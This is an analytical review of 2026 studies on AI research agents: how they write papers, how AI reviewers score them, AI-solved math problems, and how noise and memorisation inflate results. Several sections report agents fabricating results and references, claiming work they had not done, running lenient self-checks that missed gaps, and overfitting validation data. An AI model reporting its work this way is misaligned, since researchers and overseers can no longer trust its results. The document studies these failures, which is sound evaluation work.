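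The agents went wrong when interpreting their results. The human authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small datasets, often synthetic or picked by hand, and dropped them when the tests failed. The personas agent had planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The distribution-shift agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left but never fundamentally changed direction again. It wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

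The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and in about fifteen rounds their own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews included many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, such as the hand-picked data, but listed them among numerous minor complaints. The agents treated all of these as similarly important and mostly responded by adding caveats, without recognising which flaws were fatal.

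The second run of the distribution-shift project, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, ended in much the same way. Opus 4.8 had underspent its budget, but Sol spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It began testing its best candidate at scale only after it had spent most of the money.

Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, these agents didn't inflate their results. Subagents misreported findings five times, but the main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught all five. The task may partly explain the difference, because lucky reruns can raise a numerical score but don't help much with a reviewer who objects to the whole design.

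The grades are worth discounting a little, because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions, and were coauthors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. These biases could easily move a grade by a point, but they probably don't explain two clear rejections, since the agents' own reviewer had rejected the drafts too.

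### Reading the paper or checking the files

Experts needed days to grade two papers, so larger studies need a faster judge, and AI reviewers are the obvious candidate. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how far to trust them. In the study's scaffold, ResearchArena, three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, using their own ideas. The 117 papers cost about $9 each.

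An existing tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, first scored the finished papers from 0 to 10 without seeing anything else. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs, and Zhang and colleagues also inspected the files.

| Agent and model | Score from the paper alone | Score with the files | Papers that don't match their files | Papers with fabricated references | Papers with too few experiments |
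|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Judged only on its papers, Claude Code did as well as people. The same tool gave human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, an average score of 5.42, after Zhang and colleagues weighted accepted and rejected papers by the conference's acceptance rate. But the tool predicts acceptance poorly. By Zhang and colleagues' reading of its reviews, it would have accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of those that it rejected. Since about 32% of submissions are accepted, a favourable review raises the probability that a human paper was accepted to only about 41%. Kirgis and colleagues had also found this tool the most lenient of those their agents used. It recommended accepting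 early drafts of the papers that the experts later rejected.

The files, however, showed that some papers reported numbers the experiments had not produced, or baselines the agent had never run. Kimi Code planned more experiments than the others, couldn't complete them all, and sometimes invented the results. Codex reported its work much more honestly, but often because it attempted less. It presented many of its papers as pilot studies, and 41% had too little evidence. An evaluator who checked only for fabrication would therefore rank Codex well ahead, although it scored no higher than Claude Code when the files were included.

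Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a top conference. Out of 117 average human submissions to ICLR, about 37 would have been accepted. Faster processors didn't help Codex, whose average score with the files fell from 4.51 to 4.26. But the agents used models that are now several generations old, and $9 is a tiny fraction of the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for each paper.

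### Open problems set by scientists

Checking the files shows whether the numbers are real, but not whether the work answers a question scientists care about. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, chose the questions in advance. They proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups, and they thought each would merit publication if done well.

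About half of the problems were exploratory, with no single score to raise. In one, the agent had to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answer fails, so the agent first had to work out which experiment would show this.

The scientists also specified what a successful paper had to establish. Lee and colleagues turned this into three checks: whether the work is honest, complete, and up to the scientist's standard. The agents received all the conditions at the start, along with the original paper, its code and its data. They had internet access and no time limit. The researchers relaunched any agent that stopped before it judged its work complete, for up to five rounds.

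Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none passed all three checks. Of these, 114 failed the honesty check. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't done. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed this check, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. No paper by the other six agents passed it. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was both honest and complete.

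The zero is partly due to strict grading, because a paper has to meet every criterion. With 30 independent criteria and a 98% chance of meeting each, a paper would pass only 55% of the time. Some criteria concern record-keeping, and 128 of the 135 papers lacked required files or records, such as a plan written before the evaluation or a log for every training run. Many good human papers might lack them too. If the pass mark were 90% of the criteria, GPT-6 Astra would have met the scientists' standard on four of its 15 papers, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on three each. Still, 83 papers missed the scientific targets themselves.

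AI also did much of the assessment. Claude Opus 5 drafted the criteria, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. GPT-6 Astra then judged all the papers, including its own. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a follow-up study of the same papers, the judge assessed each one four times and had to justify its verdicts in writing and cite evidence. This makes careless verdicts less likely, but a model might still favour its own way of working. GPT-6 Astra's lead is therefore less certain than the finding that the models generally failed. Nobody has asked human researchers to do these projects under the same rules, so it isn't known how many would pass.

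Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions in two settings, but left them out of its schedule for one setting. It built its completeness check from that schedule, so the check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete when four planned runs were missing. In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and either wrote up the shortfall or carried on with a poorer solution. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had responded similarly to bad reviews.

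### Testing judgement without a whole project

When a whole project fails, it can be hard to tell which decision caused the failure. METR has also tested narrower acts of judgement, including two tasks in the report that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. In the evaluation-design task mentioned earlier, METR's staff found none of the AI designs useful. In the other task, scoring philosophical arguments, models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

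Designing evaluations is close to real research, because the designer has to predict what an experiment will show. Scoring arguments is less like research, and it is also harder to grade because there is no agreed answer key and a model may lose points for disagreeing with raters who are wrong. METR had used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, possibly the same task, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

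The result on evaluation design needs qualifying, because METR now places newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can be competent without being one METR would want to use.

Researchers often call the ability to tell which questions and results matter "research taste". In June, METR (2026) saw signs of poor taste in Claude Mythos 5. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. The same model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. Agents may have better taste when the choice is narrow, since AI systems have sometimes beaten human experts at predicting which of two ideas will do better, a task that Chan and colleagues describe.

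### Missing judgement or too little evidence

These results may mean that agents lack the judgement research requires. Different teams found the same faults in different models, scaffolds and fields. The agents gave up ideas on thin evidence, accepted weak checks of their own work, and narrowed the question when they should have started again. A shortage of resources doesn't explain these faults well. Opus 4.8 left most of its budget unused, and in *Into the Unknown*, where agents had no time limit, an agent's longer runs were no better than its shorter ones.

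These models were not weak in general. Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of REE's problems but produced no valid paper for Lee and colleagues. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has reported a similar gap, with its models doing worse on real tasks that employees assign than on the easier-to-verify tasks in METR's original suite. These gaps are hard to explain unless models have a weakness in deciding what to do that is separate from their ability to do it.

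The other reading is that the evidence is too limited and goes out of date too quickly to support a conclusion about what agents lack. InnovationEval has one target paper, the case studies have two, and *Into the Unknown* has 15 problems. None of these studies gave human newcomers the same project with the same limits, so the agents' failure rates can only be compared with finished work by specialists. Larger samples would take a long time to produce. The 135 papers for *Into the Unknown* took 1,943 hours of running time, not counting grading.

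Newer models also did much better on the same problems. In *Into the Unknown*, Opus 4.8 met 65% of the honesty criteria and 60% of the others, while Opus 5.5 met 90% and 80%. Owen and Bye think that recent models score far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are further evidence that AI can do long, original work, at least where a computer can check each step.

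A better scaffold might supply some of the missing judgement. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports tests of Station, the system that had contributed to a speedrun record, on five open-ended tasks. The researchers added a supervisor and regular periods of reflection to keep agents exploring and make them reconsider their approach. They report that the agents recovered known findings and made new discoveries. That is encouraging because these additions address the faults that the other studies found, but the researchers were evaluating their own extension of the system. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to improve their scaffold after the pilot runs, however, it made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't fix the underlying problems.

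The two readings are compatible, and the evidence partly supports each. The agents of 2026 judged their own research poorly, and this weakness appears too consistently to be an artefact of one test. But the evidence doesn't show that it will last. Honesty and completeness seem to be improving fast. Taste is harder to track, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

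How quickly AI improves at research depends a lot on whether it can learn to recognise good research before it can produce it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could drive quick progress, because developers could train agents to satisfy it. Their agents' own reviewer correctly rejected every draft, but all the drafts were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Zhang and colleagues tested the Stanford tool on accepted and rejected human papers, and it could barely tell them apart.

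## Open problems solved by AI as evidence

If a mathematical result comes with a formal proof, a computer can check it, so evaluators don't need a reliable reviewer. Mathematics also has thousands of questions that nobody has answered, so a model can't have memorised the answers. An AI that solves one of them has done something no human had done, whereas most benchmarks compare agents with existing human results.

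Companies choose which open problems to try, often announce only the successes, and give the AI varying amounts of help. One solved problem shows that an AI can sometimes do this kind of work, but not how often or how independently.

### How much people helped

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n variables, each either true or false, can be set so that they meet every condition in a logical formula, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any algorithm needs exponential time on the hardest formulas, meaning at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains the hypothesis for a general audience.

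Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis, which says that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^(cn) time. The o(n) in the title is a quantity that becomes a vanishing fraction of n as n grows, so it eventually falls below cn for every c > 0. According to the paper's provenance statement, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and "no human input". Claude therefore seems to have found the algorithm on its own, though Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to improve the paper's presentation. The paper is also labelled "Human understanding: some parts", which makes it unlikely that the researchers supplied the main ideas.

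An internal OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis independently at about the same time. This makes it less likely that either result was a fluke, although recent human work may have brought the problem within reach of both models.

In the same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two similar assumptions, one about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and the other about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams said that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it. The published theorem is therefore stronger than what the model reached alone. But because they made their changes after the model had a proof, anyone with its original output could still separate the two contributions.

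Separating the AI's contribution from the human's would be much harder for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes the proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude and released on 20 November. Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Counting messages or lines of text wouldn't measure Alpöge's share, because one early hint can save months on a hopeless approach. Anthropic could get a better idea of it by giving the same model the problem again, with no guidance or internet access. A newer model wouldn't be a reliable substitute, because it might have seen the proof in training.

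People can also help without contributing any mathematics. In August 2026, Claude proved a new lower bound while attempting the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going", and Anthropic thinks they helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism.

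This was not a standalone run, because Claude might have given up after the first 650 ideas if no one had told it to continue. Telling agents to continue after each record also made a large difference in the speedrun. But needing such messages is weak evidence of what the AI can't do, because a scaffold could send them automatically. It would be much harder for a scaffold to replace Alpöge's guidance.

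### The missing denominator

A company's announcement that its model solved ten problems could look the same whether the company tried the model on 20 problems or 5,000, but the success rate would be one in two in the first case and one in 500 in the second.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results by an internal version of its Astra model. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that there was no information on how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems. That would be a success rate of about 2%, but the rumour is the only source for the number of attempts.

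In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

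According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI calls only 63% of the 372 fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, just under 6% of the problems tried.

Since most results took a single prompt, this rate is easier to interpret than a best-of-k score, but it doesn't show what more attempts would achieve. If every problem had the same 6% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten independent attempts at each would solve nearly half of them. More likely, the model can solve some problems easily and has almost no chance on most, so repeated attempts would add much less.

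Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. The rate also depends on the list, which may explain the difference.

Failed attempts also raise the cost of each result. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the value of that computing at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent nearly 11 times that per result, or about $1,100 to $11,000. Failures may well have cost more, since an agent that finds a proof can stop early.

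The three-hour average is a poor guide to how much computing the most famous results needed. One paper in the release proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI said this result had not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours. TechSpot reports that OpenAI had earlier spent millions of dollars on computing to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

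The release also shows why manuscripts are a poor unit for counting errors. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. The withdrawal rate of 0.4% (3 of 722) reflects only fatal errors found within a day.

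Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In November the Xena Project (2026), which promotes such formal proofs, put the share at about 45% of the papers. A 9% success rate is much more useful if a program can pick out the correct proofs, because the other 91% of attempts then waste only computing time. If neither the model nor another program can identify the wrong proofs, experts might have to read thousands of them to find a few hundred correct ones.

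### Problem lists of known length

Google DeepMind reported how many problems it tried with its AlphaEvolve agent, as well as how many succeeded. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, a grader scores the new versions, and the best ones become the starting points for further changes. Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, applied it to more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

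The matches and the improvements are different kinds of evidence. The model may have seen the best known results in training, so memory could partly explain the matches, but it can't have seen the improvements. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

AlphaEvolve's 20% and the October release's 9% are not directly comparable. AlphaEvolve worked on problems that a program could score, so it had feedback throughout, and any improvement on the record counted. Outside mathematicians suggested many of the problems and advised on how to set them up. OpenAI's model usually had to prove or disprove a general statement. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, so the model did much more than search for objects with a particular property.

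Letting outsiders choose the problems makes selective reporting harder. For First Proof, a challenge held in February 2026, mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions they had found but not published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. The model probably solved at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*; OpenAI had first claimed six. Five out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81% for the success rate. The problems were also not open in the usual sense, because mathematicians had already solved them.

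| Problem set | Who chose the problems | Problems tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Google DeepMind and outside mathematicians | More than 50 | Matched the best known result on about 75%, improved it on about 20% |
| First Proof, February 2026 | Outside mathematicians | 10 | Probably solved at least 5 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | Not stated | Announced 10 results |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | OpenAI | About 4,000 | Solved or made progress on 372 |

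Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a fixed list of unsolved mathematics problems. A company can't quietly omit a problem that its model failed to solve, because everyone can see that the problem remains unsolved. In *About FrontierMath*, Epoch accepts the problems solved in 2026 as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Epoch intends the list to answer questions that existence proofs leave open, beginning with how significant the results are. It sorts the problems into tiers of significance using the opinions of mathematicians, mainly those on its editorial board.

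It is useful to rate a problem's significance before an AI solves it, because the problem may seem easier or less interesting afterwards. The tiers are still matters of opinion, and a fixed list of problems doesn't limit the number of attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success. A company should therefore publish the number of attempts and their total cost with the solution.

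### Whether the result is new

Deciding whether a problem is still open can be hard. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In a catalogue like this, "open" can only mean that the person who maintains it doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that its model had solved ten open problems from Bloom's catalogue. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof*, Bloom pointed out within days that the model had found solutions already in the literature.

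Finding a forgotten paper is useful, and a model may well do it faster than a person when there are hundreds of obscure problems to look up. But it is evidence of skill at searching the literature, and counting it as discovery would greatly exaggerate what the model can do.

OpenAI's next major claim about an Erdős problem was much easier to check for novelty. The unit distance problem, from 1946, is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes it as an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs. A fixed δ above zero is enough to refute the conjecture.

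On 16 April, before the announcement, Bloom named the problem among the ten best Erdős problems. vzocca writes in *A Discovery by Accident?* that Bloom chose it as an example of a hard question that had resisted intensive study. Many specialists would have noticed a published solution to such a well-known problem. Bloom is also listed as an author on the paper that verified the counterexample.

Few specialists follow the more obscure problems, so somebody has to search for earlier solutions. Claude did some of this searching for its August result on the Riemann hypothesis. Its subagents downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had already made the finding, and Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined the work. An automated search may miss a result that an older paper states in different terms, so asking an expert is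 still a useful second check.

Even if nobody has published a theorem, most of the ideas behind it may be in the training data. OpenAI's paper on the zeta function proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain when certain multiples are removed, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Agents combined established methods in a similar way on REE, but the combination in the zeta function paper settled a question that specialists had been unable to answer with the same literature. It is therefore not a minor achievement, even if it is recombination.

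### What a computer-checked proof leaves open

To check a proof, Lean needs a formal statement of the theorem and a sequence of steps that leads to it from accepted axioms. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows the rules. If the proof passes, the formal statement is true, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, but this takes much less reading than checking the proof. For OpenAI's August results, noze counts 12 formal statements to compare with the claims, instead of 249 pages of argument. The formal version of the zeta result in the October release is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch.

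A theorem about algorithms is harder to formalise because the formal version must also define what counts as an algorithm and how to count its steps. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's formal proof about 3-SAT covers a weaker theorem than the company announced. Anthropic's paper on the same problem discloses that AI models compared its Lean proof with the printed one. There is little reason to doubt that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, especially since researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. But for a less prominent result, a model that misreads a theorem when formalising it might repeat the mistake when comparing the two versions.

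A correct proof can also be almost impossible to read. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, later confirmed a version with 76,000 lines. Lean accepts both, but mathematicians are much more likely to learn something from the shorter one.

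Checking a proof also doesn't show how important the result is. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponent in the running time for finding three numbers that add up to zero from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n^2, so the result has no obvious practical use. It matters because researchers had assumed that no such improvement was possible and had used that assumption to argue that other problems were hard.

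In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical implications of any result in OpenAI's October release, but considers this a poor objection. He expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 cases could use them for many other things, some practical. In *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), mathematicians advising OpenAI similarly call the papers "the beginning, not the completion". On this view, part of a result's value comes from what people later do with it, and it is too early to measure that for most of the proofs of 2026.

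Lean also doesn't record who had which idea. That information has to come from prompts, logs and honest accounts by the people involved, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results. Researchers can't rerun the others because OpenAI hasn't released the model, so the company's own description is currently the main evidence of how little help the model had. An independent group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. OpenAI replied that such tests help it develop tools for science.

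### From proofs to laboratory experiments

In November 2026, OpenAI reported using its general-purpose models to design new proteins that attach to chosen target molecules (OpenAI, 2026, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*). Laboratory tests of proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's (2026) summary of a report in *Nature*.

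This result includes the number of attempts, and the proteins were new. But specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the 11% is the success rate of the whole system. To find out what GPT-6.2 added, researchers would have to test designs from the specialised models alone, for the same targets and in the same laboratory. Human protein designers could provide another baseline.

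Whether 11% is good also depends on how much time and money each test takes. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of 20 has a 90% chance of at least one success. That may be good enough for a laboratory that can cheaply test hundreds of designs. If each test took a year, even a much higher rate might be too low. In mathematics, an agent can discard a failed idea and try another within minutes, as Claude did 650 times.

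Laboratory results are also less conclusive than proofs. A contaminated sample or faulty instrument can make a measurement wrong, and a protein that binds in a test tube may do nothing useful in a living body. Researchers have to decide which explanations to rule out and when they have enough evidence, and a proof-checking kernel cannot verify those decisions.

The need for such decisions may also help explain why OpenAI's internal models solved hundreds of open mathematical problems while GPT-6 Astra did so poorly on the scientists' questions in *Into the Unknown*. Most of the scientists' projects ran entirely on computers, so physical experiments don't explain the difference. The two tests also used different models and scaffolds, which could account for some of it.

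## Chance, prior knowledge and cheating in the results

A proof that passes Lean's kernel is correct no matter how many failed attempts came before it. But most other results in AI research are measurements, and an agent that measures often enough will eventually get a good number by luck. A high score can also come from a solution the model has memorised or from a flaw in the test.

### Keeping the best of many noisy runs

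Suppose the script from the first example now takes 400 seconds on average, and its run times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 seconds. An agent that changes nothing and reports its fastest run will still seem to have made progress. The fastest of 10 runs will take about 394 seconds on average, and the fastest of 100 about 390.

*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula by which the expected best of n normal draws lies about (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations from the mean. This is 1.54 standard deviations for 10 runs, 2.50 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The false gain grows slowly with the number of runs, but small gains often matter. With 100 runs, a standard deviation of 0.6% produces a false gain of 1.5% on average, as large as the best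 improvement in METR's speedrun test.

Choosing the best attempt is legitimate if the attempts differ in quality, but their scores usually differ partly by luck. If true quality varies with standard deviation s, and independent measurement errors have standard deviation e, only a share s²/(s² + e²) of the winner's apparent lead is real. With s = 1 point and e = 2 points, the best of 10 candidates appears to be 3.4 points above average, but only 0.7 points of that lead would remain if it were measured again.

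*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much such selection inflates real results. Hu and Tang had small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a fixed set of test items, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then scored the final instructions on 600 items not used in the selection. The loop's own score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

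Large test sets seem to prevent most overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studied Claude agents on eight machine learning datasets, most of them with 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples. Fresh agents could largely reproduce the results from a description of only 32 tokens, which is too short to hold many quirks of the validation data. Agents also did at least as well when they learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best, not its score. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data in 38 of 102 cases.

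### Checking the winner again

The simplest remedy is to run the winner again with fresh seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a case in which this reversed a ranking. An evolutionary search and a random search each looked for extra reward signals for training other AI systems. After three seeds per task, the best evolutionary candidate had scored 0.707 and the best random one 0.610. With ten fresh seeds, all three evolutionary finalists did worse and all three random finalists did better. The eventual evolutionary winner scored 0.596 and the random one 0.632. Choosing candidates for scores that were partly luck can explain the falls but not the rises, which may be due to differences between the two sets of seeds.

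*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) turns this remedy into a rule for research agents:

1. Rank the candidates, treating runs that differ only in their seed as one candidate.
2. Rerun the top few on seeds that nobody has used before.
3. Report the average of the new runs instead of the original best.
4. Credit an improvement only if it exceeds the baseline by at least twice the noise.

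Prime Intellect's eight validation runs for each claimed speedrun record served the same purpose. Any such check becomes less reliable if an agent can attempt it many times. If a useless change has a 2% chance of passing, an agent that submits 50 such changes has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

Held-out tests, which use data kept out of the search, give an unbiased estimate of the final result but don't necessarily improve it. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. They also tried choosing a candidate on half of the selection items and confirming it on the other half. Over whole runs, this did no better than accepting the highest scorer, perhaps because it left fewer items for choosing the candidate.

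Rerunning the same code also can't show whether the idea behind it is good. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write several independent programs for each idea, selected the best, and compared it with new programs for the same idea. Across 31 classification tasks, the selected programs scored about 0.4 percentage points higher. That advantage comes from the particular program, so evaluators who credit it to the idea will overrate the idea. But the effect was small and uneven. In one analysis, removing a single task reduced it from 0.33 points to 0.01.

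### What the scaffold contributes

Noise also makes it hard to tell whether one scaffold is better than another. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six scaffolds around the same model, GPT-5.4. Each scaffold ran three times on each of 18 machine learning tasks, for a total of 324 runs of 100 experiments each. All six used the same code editor and the same software for running experiments, so they differed only in how they decided what to try next. The researchers took the program with the best validation score from each run and tested it once on held-out data.

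The score was the improvement over the starting method, usually as a share of the distance between the worst and best possible values. The six average scores ranged from 0.132 to 0.193, so the best scaffold got about 46% more improvement than the worst from the same model. More elaborate searches were not reliably better. AI Scientist v2, which searches a tree of solutions and keeps a journal of past experiments, scored 0.193, while Autoresearch, which keeps a change if it helps and otherwise undoes it, scored 0.192.

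A difference of 0.001 is too small to be meaningful here, because results varied so much between runs. On one task, AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.349 over three runs, with a spread of ±0.339. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later tested their own human-built scaffold on the benchmark in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. It scored 0.196, ahead of all six, with an error between seeds of about 0.010. They note that the differences between the leading agents are small relative to the error between seeds. A pared-down version of an older scaffold scored 0.150, more than three standard errors lower, so the choice of scaffold matters even though the order of the leaders is uncertain.

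The same study shows why a hidden score should decide which changes to keep. Srikanth and colleagues had an agent rewrite a research agent's code over eight days, and accepted a rewrite only if it raised a score that the research agent could not see. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the visible score. Even a hidden score is noisy, and if it lets through one bad rewrite, every later version builds on it.

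### What the model already knew

What a model has memorised can inflate its result as much as luck can. In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, contestants train a small network to sort tiny images into ten classes, aiming to reach 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one A100 processor. Researchers who tested three models found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had memorised an earlier record-setting program in full, while Fable 5 had memorised the current one, which was more than a fifth faster. If every model had started from an ordinary slow program, Fable 5 could have gained that much over the others through memory alone.

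The researchers instead gave each model the current record to improve on. MLS-Bench's strong known baselines also make it less useful for a model to remember existing methods, but they don't cover methods that the designers missed or couldn't reproduce. Showing agents these baselines may also encourage imitation. Lyu and colleagues found that, for the three weakest of their five main models, code that most resembled a higher-scoring baseline tended to score higher.

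Date cut-offs, which admit only work published after a model's training data ends, must be updated constantly. InnovationEval's cut-off stopped working within months, because newer models had been trained on the target paper. Publication dates can also be misleading, because researchers often release a preprint or code long before the official version.

Blocking internet access stops an agent from looking up the answer but not from remembering it. How much the block matters depends on what the agent could have found online. When Lyu and colleagues gave agents a web search tool on MLS-Bench, the gains were generally modest, and ordinary repeated attempts easily matched them. In the NanoGPT speedrun, access to other contestants' submissions seemed to help a great deal, probably because those submissions addressed exactly the same problem, whereas MLS-Bench had already given agents the best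 known methods. Blocking the internet also removes a tool that every human researcher uses, so a blocked run can understate what an agent would do in practice.

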